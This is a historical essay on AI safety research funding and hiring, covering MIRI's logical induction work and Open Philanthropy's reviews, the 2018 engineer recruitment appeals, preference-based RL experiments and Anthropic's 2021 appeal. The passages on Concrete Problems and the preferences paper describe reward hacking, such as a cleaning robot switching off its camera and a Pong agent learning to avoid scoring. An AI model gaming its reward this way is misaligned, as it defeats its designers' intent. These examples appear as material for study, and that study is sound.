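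Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a single condition that yields both, and published it in *Logical Induction* in September 2016. They treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every day the market prices each mathematical claim between $0 and $1, and a share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles some of the claims.

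A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices. It must be efficient, in the sense that its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. To value its holdings on day n, one considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to the claims that is logically consistent with what the other program has proved by then. Let V be the set of all the values that the holdings could have, over all days and all such assignments. The trader exploits the market if V has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that it risks only a limited loss for an unlimited possible gain. The criterion is then:

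No efficient trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the prices for the ten possible values of a digit of π add up to $1.20. A trader can sell one share in each value, collect $1.20, and later owe only $1, because exactly one value is correct. If the market kept making mistakes this large forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the total must approach $1.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, for later and later digits that nobody can compute in the time available. A trader can sell a share, wait until the digit becomes known, and then sell another. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader gains 20 cents per sale on average, and it can limit its losses by keeping its stakes small. So the price must approach 10 cents, provided no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance.

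Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It runs through all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and each day looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow to use. The criterion also applies only in the long run, so prices on any particular day may be badly wrong. One of the advisers had already objected that "Inductive Coherence" described what a system would believe eventually, whereas the danger comes from a system that thinks for a limited time and then acts. The same objection applies to logical induction.

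Still, in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had declined to give the year before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research, given most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

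### Could any result have counted against MIRI?

In a blog post published when MIRI announced the grant, Soares described the 2016 reviews as "generally negative", thought most of the criticisms reasonable, and wrote that they mostly matched what he had predicted (MIRI 2016). Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had asked him for predictions before the papers went out. His probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions, and what the reviewers later wrote, were as follows.

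| Work | Bad | Middling | Good | What the reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear enough, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little added to existing knowledge; doubts about the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone |

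Soares deserves credit for making his predictions in advance, since anyone can explain away a bad review afterwards. But the reviews were still informative, just as an examiner learns something when a student fails an examination he predicted he would fail. Soares's main argument was that the papers were poor evidence because their value lay in how they fitted together, which outsiders would not see without long conversations.

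Yudkowsky went further in comments he wrote before the reviews. He expected the techniques that finally made AI safe to have very simple cores, and he expected any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years to think he could have found them himself. He wrote that when MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, MIRI was "flailing around". By that standard, failing to impress a reviewer would not count against a paper, and the paper that only 20 people could have started would be the least promising of the set.

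Taken alone, Yudkowsky's view would make it nearly impossible for a reviewer to find against MIRI on the basis of its mathematics. But Soares did commit himself, saying he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws. One reviewer came close to finding one, writing that the validity of the results in "Asymptotic Convergence" "cannot be established", though the proof could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

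He also said he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about uncertainty in mathematics, understood the result, and still thought the result was irrelevant. No adviser's published review quite fits that description. The adviser who read "Asymptotic Convergence" thought the results barely addressed the problem, but was also unsure what MIRI had in mind. MIRI would also have a large say in who counted as understanding its reasons and the result, which weakens the test.

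Dewey's review came closest to a fair test of MIRI's research, because he had worked with MIRI before, had a background in the subject, and spent 100 hours on the review. In the discussion under MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraising appeal, Soares admitted that Dewey's scepticism had surprised him, and he blamed it largely on his own explanations. Dewey had kept asking which specific failure an AI would show if its makers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares said he had tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. He added that a summary Dewey wrote halfway through had shown many misunderstandings. A critic in the same discussion replied that blaming the adverse review on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The critic also said that if MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey,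 its prospects of working with the wider AI community looked grim.

The critic's charge is too strong, because Soares offered tests that did not depend on reviewers. He hoped people could eventually judge MIRI by its record of solving or failing to solve its problems, and he had set an ambitious goal for 2020: a version of AIXI, the ideal learning agent, that treats itself as part of the world it is learning about. He also named two beliefs behind his disagreement with the advisers. Compared with them, he thought it would be harder to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and easier to influence which kind of AI came first through basic research. Events could count against the second belief, and they have, because the companies that lead the field built large trained networks whose reasoning nobody understood in a principled way.

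### Did the advisers simply prefer experiments?

There are good reasons to suspect the advisers of bias. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper about preventing accidents in machine-learning systems, with two other researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers shared an intuition that safety research works best close to cutting-edge machine learning, and Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had almost no practical experience of it. When asked what good research on reasoning would look like, one adviser chose a fix for a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how well things are going. Another listed better approaches to the problem in "Asymptotic Convergence", with papers by Christiano and Steinhardt at the top, but admitted that the sample was "very biased".

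This preference probably did affect the finding on relevance, which rested on a forecast that builders of advanced AI would train systems to reason well and check the results by experiment, without proving much about them. Someone who expected a more principled kind of AI would have scored the same papers higher. But the advisers stated their forecast openly, and it has proved a good one so far. They also weren't uniformly hostile. One adviser doubted that Fallenstein and Kumar's problem would arise in practice but still rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

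A preference for experiments explains much less of the finding on progress. The harshest remarks about how easy the theorems were came from outside experts who judged them as mathematics. They also complained that the proofs were loose, that the algorithms were hopelessly slow, and that the papers missed relevant literature. Soares answered some of this well, pointing out, for instance, that the standard algorithm one reviewer proposed fails on an example in the paper. But he agreed with nearly all of another review, which said the paper added very little.

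Christiano's opinion is harder to interpret. Of the four advisers, he had thought about these questions longest and tended to be the most favourable to MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better, in which case the others were probably too harsh. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people seldom spend years on research they find unpromising. Dewey's case suggests that familiarity alone was not enough to make someone favour MIRI's work.

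### One funder's opinion and the community's

Open Philanthropy was judging usefulness, asking where money would do most to reduce risk. Its "we" mainly meant Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. Their views and those of their advisers don't represent the readers of LessWrong, whom nobody polled. The verdict also wasn't permanent, since in 2026 the same funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, made a grant to Resolution for theoretical work.

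Some of the funder's decisions nevertheless concerned esteem. It chose the size of the first grant partly as a public signal. Its comparison with an unsupervised graduate student placed MIRI's researchers near the bottom of the academic ladder, at a time when many rationalists considered them among the best minds working on the problem. Esteem mattered even more clearly in the renewal, because the reviewer who swayed the decision had to be interested in AI safety, rated highly by one of the funder's close advisers, and regarded as outstanding by machine-learning researchers. LessWrong's admiration would not have been enough to win MIRI's mathematics its largest grant yet in 2017, which depended on the support of someone with prestige in machine learning.

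It is less clear whether the review lowered MIRI's standing among its own supporters. Its autumn 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 of a $750,000 target, while two fundraisers the year before had raised about $955,000. The critic who had spoken of a mystical tradition suspected the review had put donors off. But donors may just as well have expected Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's future needs, and by late December others had made up the shortfall. An academic in the same discussion, who worked in neither AI nor decision theory, thought respect for MIRI in universities was steadily rising.

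The critic's own response is the clearest example of deference. He had bet Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the last. He lost, and Shulman directed the money to MIRI. The critic joked about his poor judgement and added that MIRI must be doing better than he had thought.

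## Two calls for software engineers in November 2018

In 2017, MIRI received its largest grant yet and began a new line of research that needed programmers. It publicly appealed for them in November 2018. That same month Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, published a guide for programmers who wanted to do safety work at places like Google and OpenAI. Both appeals used Google's programmers as the standard, and neither required a doctorate. By the end of 2020 MIRI had lost hope in the research it wanted engineers for, but 80,000 Hours was still recommending Olsson's route in 2022.

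### Experiments waiting for programmers

The laboratories had work for engineers partly because some researchers had recast AI safety as a set of experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues chose five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them all with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera, an example of reward hacking. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask the staff about every object. It should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

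They also proposed experiments. To study the vase problem, for example, a programmer could build a simple simulated world in which an agent has to move a block past many vases. The agent earns reward only for moving the block, and the vases are in different places each time. The experiment tests whether the agent can learn to avoid breaking the vases without being told to.

Amodei and his colleagues used an example that MIRI had also used, an evolved circuit that turned into a radio. The example could justify hiring either a logician or a programmer. Soares and Fallenstein had concluded from it that testing would never be enough. Amodei and his colleagues treated it as an instance of reward hacking. They remarked that research on reward hacking had so far been mostly theoretical, and they wanted experiments that would provoke it on purpose.

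"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described MIRI's work as pitched at "a more philosophical level" and little concerned with modern machine learning. It also avoided superintelligence, arguing that extreme scenarios can lead to needlessly speculative discussion. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's six authors, had told MIRI about much the same approach two years earlier. The approach was a sensible way to get academics who thought alignment was fringe to listen.

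Paul Christiano, another of the six, gave a reason to expect that such experiments would still matter when AI became dangerous. He thought people might build an AI as capable as humans without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he called such a system "prosaic". Nobody knew how to align one, and building it would not necessarily teach anyone how. He therefore thought researchers should prioritize this case, and the work became known as prosaic alignment. Researchers can start it on existing systems, which is its great practical advantage. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then moved to OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast.

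### Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the designers normally write the code that computes it. In a video game, they can use the score. Writing code that scores a backflip is much harder, although almost anyone can tell which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on judgements of that kind.

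Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted in a simulated world and tried to maximise the reward estimated by a second neural network, the reward predictor. The software showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent, and the person picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to judge. The reward predictor learned from these choices and passed its improved estimates back to the agent.

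Let R1 and R2 be the total rewards that the predictor gives to the two clips. It then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

P = e^(R1) / (e^(R1) + e^(R2))

If R1 exceeds R2 by 2, P is about 0.88. Training penalises the predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is about 0.13 if the person prefers the first clip and 2.13 if they prefer the second, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Because people sometimes answer wrongly by mistake, the researchers assumed that a tenth of all answers were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

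On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to train an agent to perform nearly as well as one that received the true reward. Contractors made most of the comparisons, typically taking three to five seconds each. The seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each and gave mixed results. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the game's own score under the same training method, because people gave it credit for just getting closer to the car in front. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

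These results showed that the method could work, but gave less evidence of how reliably it would. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human judges, and they judged the backflips themselves.

The formula goes back to a statistical model from 1952 and works like the Elo ratings that predict who will win a chess game. Other researchers had already used the same basic approach on small problems. Christiano and his colleagues saw their key contribution as making it work with deep reinforcement learning, and much of that work was engineering. They trained three reward predictors on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a predictor could have relied on it instead of learning how the game works. They also removed the signals that an episode had ended, because the agent could have used them to detect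 when it had failed.

They also had to build a website for the contractors and write their instructions. Contractors were to play each game for five minutes before judging it, and to message "@tom" if the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes. This was presumably Tom Brown, the paper's third author, who had built web start-ups. Olsson considered him one of the more successful research engineers she knew.

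One of the most useful findings would have been hard to reach by argument alone. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. *Concrete Problems* had listed a reward function fixed in advance as a possible defence against some kinds of reward hacking, but warned that it might create other weaknesses, and the long rallies were an example of one.

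*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), published in the same month as the two appeals, combined the comparisons with recordings of people playing. The method later became famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2018, OpenAI's safety team was just starting on its plan to apply the method to language models. OpenAI went on to use it to train ChatGPT, and it became a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant.

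### Six weeks instead of six years

Daniel Ziegler, the safety team's first research engineer, was one of the people starting on it. On 2 November 2018, the 80,000 Hours podcast published *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a long conversation with him and Olsson. Olsson's written guide accompanied the conversation.

In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson wrote that not all questions in AI safety "are best tackled with abstract mathematics research", and that some were suited to coding experiments. This left plenty of room for mathematics, whereas four years earlier Soares had sent newcomers to MIRI straight to it.

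A reader needed a technical degree or similar experience, enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview, an interest in AI safety, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some jobs required nothing more. For the others, Olsson advised the following steps:

1. Read two engineers' accounts of debugging machine-learning programs, to find out whether the daily work appeals.
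2. Take an online course in the basics, if possible during paid working hours.
3. Choose a subfield that matters to a particular laboratory, read a few dozen of its main papers, and reprogram some of the basic algorithms. This takes at least 200 hours.
4. Ask the team for comments on the study plan, and then apply.

She told readers not to bother with original research at this stage, or even with safety.

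Ziegler had already more or less tested this plan. He studied computer science at MIT, where his research involved proving that a file system would never lose data. He then started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks, partly because he had no research question he badly wanted to answer. In January 2018 he knew only the basics of machine learning. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, pointed him to a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate worked on them full time for about six weeks, sometimes for 12 hours a day. They read 20 to 30 of the papers and programmed a handful of the algorithms, each of which took two to ten days. Ziegler then passed OpenAI's interviews and started in May.

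Persistence helped in this work. Ziegler and his housemate lost a week to a library function that silently failed to pass on the signal their network was supposed to learn from. They also found that exactly how they prepared the Atari images mattered more than some bugs in their code. Olsson thought that machine learning was "not that hard", just frustrating, and guessed that most software developers could make the move if they had the time. Yudkowsky had a very different idea of who could help when he searched for stars of the mathematics olympiads.

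Olsson and Ziegler both thought they were learning more in their jobs than they would in a doctoral programme, but neither opposed doctorates. Olsson, who had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years, compared a doctoral programme to a workshop full of tools, which is useful to people who arrive with a project and frustrating to people who don't. Ziegler thought it was hard to learn how to do research and how to work on AI safety at the same time, and both agreed that someone could reasonably learn research in another subject first, as Christiano had.

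Ziegler's experience is a poor guide to how the average applicant would fare, because he had an unusually strong background, savings, a partner to study with and direct advice from the team's leader. He admitted that his knowledge was still shaky after the six weeks, and doubted that many others had tried the same. Olsson stressed that she had been lucky, because OpenAI happened to be hiring when she wanted to leave her doctorate.

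Ryan Carey gave a more measured estimate the next year in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, an interview with Bye (2019). Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who also coached people entering the field, said the bar was "high, but not insanely so". In his view, someone with a couple of years as a Google engineer and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top company laboratory, and someone with less prestigious experience had a fair chance at a top academic one. He advised spending a month reproducing a paper from a safety workshop, and thought six months of such programming was the right choice much more often than six months of mathematics. Bye also showed the advice to Ziegler, who agreed with it.

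### What MIRI wanted engineers for

Olsson's list of vacancies included MIRI, so the two appeals weren't formally rivals. Ziegler had received an offer from MIRI before choosing OpenAI. But the work at MIRI was quite different. Soares (2018) explained it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which he signed on behalf of several colleagues who helped write it.

Soares called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A child may ask how infinity plus 8 can still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 equal to 0. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor found better concepts. Two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly, so adding eight items to an endless list leaves its size unchanged, and "infinity minus infinity" has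 no single answer. After that, an ordinary student could learn it. Soares thought that people were still as confused about concepts like "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI as they had been about infinity before Cantor.

He wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up this work only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. Now he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had ideas they wanted to test by building software. They hoped to find a method, transparent from the start, to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. They also wanted to build parts of a thinking system whose workings people could follow, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet set up on a computer.

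Soares disagreed with the premise behind the laboratories' experiments. He expected that even with great progress on making current systems more robust, an advanced AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". He wanted an alternative to the kind of AI that Christiano hoped to align. He still called Christiano "a top-tier researcher" who was tackling the core of the problem, so his respect evidently didn't depend on whether someone proved theorems or ran experiments.

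MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programs resemble mathematical definitions. Before a Haskell program runs, the computer checks that its parts fit together. This check uses ideas from type theory, a branch of logic that Soares had recommended to MIRI's mathematicians in 2014. MIRI therefore wanted the engineers closest to mathematics. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

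MIRI said it wanted candidates as good as a high-end Google programmer, but they did not need a doctorate, research experience or "a halo of destiny". MIRI had also become somewhat less strict about research taste because it now had a better idea of where the work was going.

Around the same time, MIRI announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, who maintained a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor, provided the initial money. The announcement was also an appeal to other functional programmers (people who work in languages like Haskell), and it used Kmett's name to reach a community where MIRI had little standing. But Kmett, MIRI's best-known engineer, divided his time between recruitment and his own project, a language for writing complex programs with known properties. MIRI did not count that project as part of its core research,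 so he was not working on the problems it was advertising.

### Research behind closed doors

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results to itself unless it specifically decided to release them. His main worry was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought an idea like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish, because storing a lower and an upper limit for every number makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to inventing the methods used in software that recognises cats, even though a programmer can write such software without thinking much about probability. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

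His other reasons were more practical. Researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to avoid having it, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group. Explaining half-finished ideas also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from his explanations.

Soares acknowledged that, as a result, MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get less outside criticism, and give donors less information. He expected these drawbacks to be "substantial", and hoped to offset the difficulty with attracting and judging researchers through workshops and internships. One was a four-and-a-half-day workshop for computer scientists, open only to people the recruiter Buck Shlegeris thought were probably good enough for MIRI to hire.

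### Five hires

In November 2018, Buck Shlegeris wrote online that MIRI would like to hire dozens of engineers but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. In a 2019 question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who could find only two new engineers, Kmett and James Payor, asked him what had gone wrong. Shlegeris replied that the true number was about five, so he had been off by a factor of two.

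He gave several reasons, speaking only for himself. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier, because small differences in ability led to large differences in output. The Haskell abstractions helped programmers who understood them and hindered everyone else. MIRI had few layers of management, so engineers had to understand the whole programme in order to decide for themselves what to work on. He also wanted to know people well before making an offer, which delayed hiring. He thought that with more managers, MIRI might be able to hire engineers who were excellent in most ways but lacked a particular strength it required at the time.

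MIRI's next two annual reviews were increasingly gloomy. At the end of 2019, MIRI saw "steady progress" but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach itself. Soares said the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI repeated this judgment in its LessWrong summary, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches.

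Agent foundations research continued after the engineering project ended, though MIRI later closed its theory team too. The public research MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was mathematical work by Scott Garrabrant on how to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings, and by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on reasoning under deep uncertainty.

### Why only one route lasted

The number of engineers hired does not explain much by itself. OpenAI's safety team had only about six members when Ziegler gave his interview. He had arrived in May, a second engineer had just started, and a third was due the following week. MIRI hired five engineers in a year, which was not obviously slower than OpenAI's pace, though well short of what MIRI had hoped for.

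MIRI lacked managers, but OpenAI may have lacked them too. Olsson said that her team at Google could have done more with more people able to train newcomers, and she had the impression that OpenAI also needed managers. But an engineer at OpenAI needed less managing than one at MIRI. Research scientists at OpenAI already had ideas they wanted someone to program, and Ziegler could take over that work while making the smaller decisions himself. MIRI expected its engineers to work out for themselves what to do in a research programme they could not have read about before they joined. This secrecy probably made its lack of managers more harmful.

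The two hiring bars seemed almost the same, since both appeals mentioned Google, but MIRI's was in practice higher, or at least more unusual. An applicant to OpenAI could practise on the same papers, games and code that the laboratory used and compare the results with published scores, while an applicant to MIRI could learn Haskell and some advanced type theory. Shlegeris suggested that it might be worth taking a Haskell job in case MIRI later made an offer, but he felt awkward about recommending a plan aimed at a single employer. Carey's advice was much less risky, because people who failed to get a safety job could apply for plenty of ordinary machine learning jobs.

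Nobody knows how many good programmers the secrecy put off. Soares had predicted that it would hurt recruitment, but Shlegeris did not mention it among his reasons for the shortfall. Its clearest effect is that outsiders cannot judge whether the work failed because the ideas were wrong or because too few people worked on them, since MIRI published so little of it. The senior staff blamed the approach. MIRI had enough money in 2020 to skip its winter fundraiser, so funding was not the obstacle.

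The research results probably mattered most. If the new foundations had started to work, MIRI would have had good reason to keep hiring, whether quickly or slowly. But the jobs depended on MIRI's confidence in one set of ideas, and they disappeared when it lost that confidence. Olsson's route was durable because readers could choose among several employers with different projects, and the skills they learned were useful even to companies with no interest in safety. That doesn't prove that the work this route led to made AI safer, or that Soares was wrong about opaque systems.

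### Whether 2018 was the turning point

The demand for engineers began before 2018 and was greatest later. Olsson had joined OpenAI as a software engineer in 2016, the year of *Concrete Problems*. The preferences experiment, which took a lot of engineering, appeared in 2017, and Shlegeris began recruiting for MIRI late that year. When 80,000 Hours updated Olsson's guide in February 2022, it thought the need for software engineers was even greater than in 2018, and that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. By then Anthropic had also appealed for engineers, with a simpler test based on contributing code to a machine-learning library. In November 2018, an outsider could for the first time find the route into this work written down, with steps and a rough number of hours.

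There is some evidence about esteem, though it is thinner. Ziegler had offers from both MIRI and OpenAI and chose OpenAI, four years after Soares had considered leaving Google to work on theorems at MIRI. Ziegler found MIRI's approach appealing, but preferred work that he could test immediately and that was closer to the methods people were likely to use in the coming decades. That is mainly a judgement about usefulness. Another engineer tried out for OpenAI's safety team, found machine learning too painful, and went to work for MIRI instead.

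In the same conversation with Wiblin and Harris, Ziegler said that people throughout OpenAI respected the safety team, and that it probably helped that the team did "legitimate-seeming ML research". Olsson said she had moved into deep learning partly for "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". So safety engineers were gaining standing, but much of it came from machine learning, which was already prestigious for reasons that had little to do with safety.

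Research scientists still ranked above engineers in the laboratories, but the gap had narrowed. Ziegler estimated that three-quarters of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, and he felt that colleagues listened to him. But he mostly built what the research scientists had thought of, and he believed that people with their own research agendas were even harder to replace than engineers. When Wiblin asked Ziegler and Olsson what they wanted to do next, Ziegler said he hoped to develop his own ideas, and Olsson hoped to manage a team.

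## Anthropic's 2021 appeal for engineers and the job titles of the labs

In November 2021, three years after Olsson's guide, Andy Jones posted an appeal for engineers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He was an engineer at Anthropic, which was less than a year old. He wrote that Anthropic also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was holding back its safety work, and that several other safety groups had told him the same. He also argued that changes in the research had made engineers necessary.

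### Something to test

Jones began with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in May 2020. He thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the faults of a dangerous future system, though he did not claim that GPT-3 itself was dangerous. For instance, a language model may give whatever answer sounds likely, and a far more capable one might do the same where nobody can check. He also thought it plausible that learning to correct such faults in GPT-3 would help to correct them later. Researchers who could previously only predict what would go wrong could therefore now run experiments.

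The hope that remedies will carry over to stronger systems is the weaker part of this argument, since a remedy may work on a weak system because the system is weak. Soares had already said in 2018 that he expected advanced systems of this kind to be too opaque to align. Jones allowed for some of this doubt, writing that experiments should never be the whole field.

He also overstated how new the experiments were. Christiano and colleagues had trained agents on human judgements four years earlier. But those agents played Atari games and did backflips, and they couldn't answer questions. A general language model let researchers study things like honesty, which hardly come up in such tasks.

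Even then, researchers had to build much of what they tested. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the company's first paper that the lack of capable, general-purpose AI had once been a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, but that the excuse was gone. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, discusses the paper in *What just happened?*, his history of safety work at the AI companies. He objects that the researchers were inventing a new kind of assistant so as to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. If he is right, some of the demand for safety engineers was demand for people to build more capable AI.

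Jones also wrote that experiments on a real AI system needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code. The size of the models explains much of this. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, and the V100 graphics chips that OpenAI used held at most 32. Storing the model takes 11 chips, and training it takes far more memory because the computer must also keep track of how to correct each parameter. Ngo puts the number of chips used to train GPT-3 at 10,000. Programmers have to write code that divides the model among the chips, passes results between them, and recovers when one fails partway through training. A researcher who wants to change one detail of the training has to work within this code.

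Jones wrote that few people in AI safety had this skill because few had tried to acquire it before the previous 18 months. The field's earlier advice supports his explanation, since it did not teach people to keep thousands of chips working together. MIRI had told newcomers to study set theory and later wanted Haskell programmers, and Olsson's readers practised on algorithms that one person could write in a few days.

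According to Jones, every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety. The only firm requirements were to be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Rather surprisingly, having thought a lot about AI safety was merely useful, as were experience with distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) and the ability to read current research papers.

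### The pull-request test

As a test, Jones asked readers whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. A library is code that many programs share. PyTorch, for example, supplies ready-made parts that researchers assemble into neural networks. Its maintainers control the official version, but anyone can copy the code, change the copy, and submit a pull request, which asks the maintainers to add the change to the official version. Automatic tests run on the new code, the maintainers criticise it, and the contributor revises it until they accept or refuse it.

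Suppose a library stores numbers in 16 bits to save memory, and a user complains that it gives 0.5 as the average of 4,096 ones. This happens because the standard 16-bit format can only represent every second whole number just above 2,048. When the running total reaches 2,048, adding 1 should give 2,049, but the computer rounds it back to 2,048. The total stays there, and dividing it by 4,096 gives 0.5.

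The fix is to keep the running total in 32 bits and convert it at the end. This may take only a few lines of code, but the contributor must find the right place among thousands of files, make the change for each kind of chip the library supports, show that it doesn't slow down other people's programs, and write a test that will catch the error if it returns.

None of this takes a doctorate or an original idea about AI. Jones liked the test because it resembled the work he and his colleagues did every day, and he reasoned that someone who could improve PyTorch could probably improve Anthropic's own code. Strangers could also check this skill, unlike the ability to see what a formula has failed to capture.

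He admitted that this was only half of the test he gave people he met. He also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and they needed a nuanced, well-considered answer to pass.

### How far away was an ordinary engineer?

Many of the comments came from programmers asking whether he meant them. One, who claimed to be a good developer but knew practically nothing about machine learning, asked how far they were from qualifying. Jones replied that someone who knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study to learn enough machine learning. Anyone without the mathematics would need longer, and the time was harder to predict because he thought people varied more in their ease with mathematics than with machine learning.

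He was answering a question about machine learning, though, and for most programmers the harder requirement was to be a great engineer. Another commenter asked how an average engineer with more than five years' experience could become the kind Jones wanted, and pointed out that the guide Jones recommended seemed to be for people with no experience. Jones had meant to publish advice on this alongside the appeal, but had found it much harder to write than he expected. In his 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith added an "important caveat" to the test. The test described people whom Anthropic would hire at once and expect to contribute in their first week, so someone who failed it might still pass later.

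One reader complained that "great" was vague, and that an engineer could be great without being able to improve a machine-learning library at short notice. Jones answered that he and several other engineers in AI safety had tried hard to define the quality but kept getting lost in the details. They were looking for tacit skill, and the test was the best description they had. His defence is reasonable, but it left engineers in the same position as young theorists had been at MIRI, where insiders recognised talent more easily than they could explain it.

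Another commenter was puzzled by the shortage, because most people at effective altruist meetups in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones gave three reasons: these engineers did not know they were wanted, they lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and Anthropic was looking for very, very good engineers. Anthropic also required staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in San Francisco, and Jones conceded that this lost it some talent. A self-taught programmer who had spent four years looking for a way in wrote that the community kept calling AI risk an emergency while implying that only the top one per cent of programmers, in the right place, could help.

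The sharpest criticism was of the question about the future of AI. A commenter argued that it would select for fluent speakers, who might be fluent because other companies had already rejected them for weak coding. The commenter added that applicants would rehearse their answers now that Jones had published the question. Jones replied that he meant engineers to ask themselves the question, and he declined to discuss how Anthropic interviewed people.

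The appeal led at least one software engineer, who had been hesitating between becoming a research scientist and a research engineer, to lean towards research engineering. The engineer's two reasons, neither related to esteem, were that the shortage seemed greater there and the barrier to entry lower.

### One title or two

Jones thought many good engineers stayed away because they imagined an older kind of laboratory, where researchers have the ideas, write rough prototypes, and hand them to engineers to clean up. These engineers applied for research posts instead and did badly, because interviewers judged them on their weaker skills. He wrote that Anthropic drew no sharp distinction between researchers and engineers, and that the distinction was fading at every company laboratory he knew. Prototypes now needed serious engineering from the start, so building them was part of the research.

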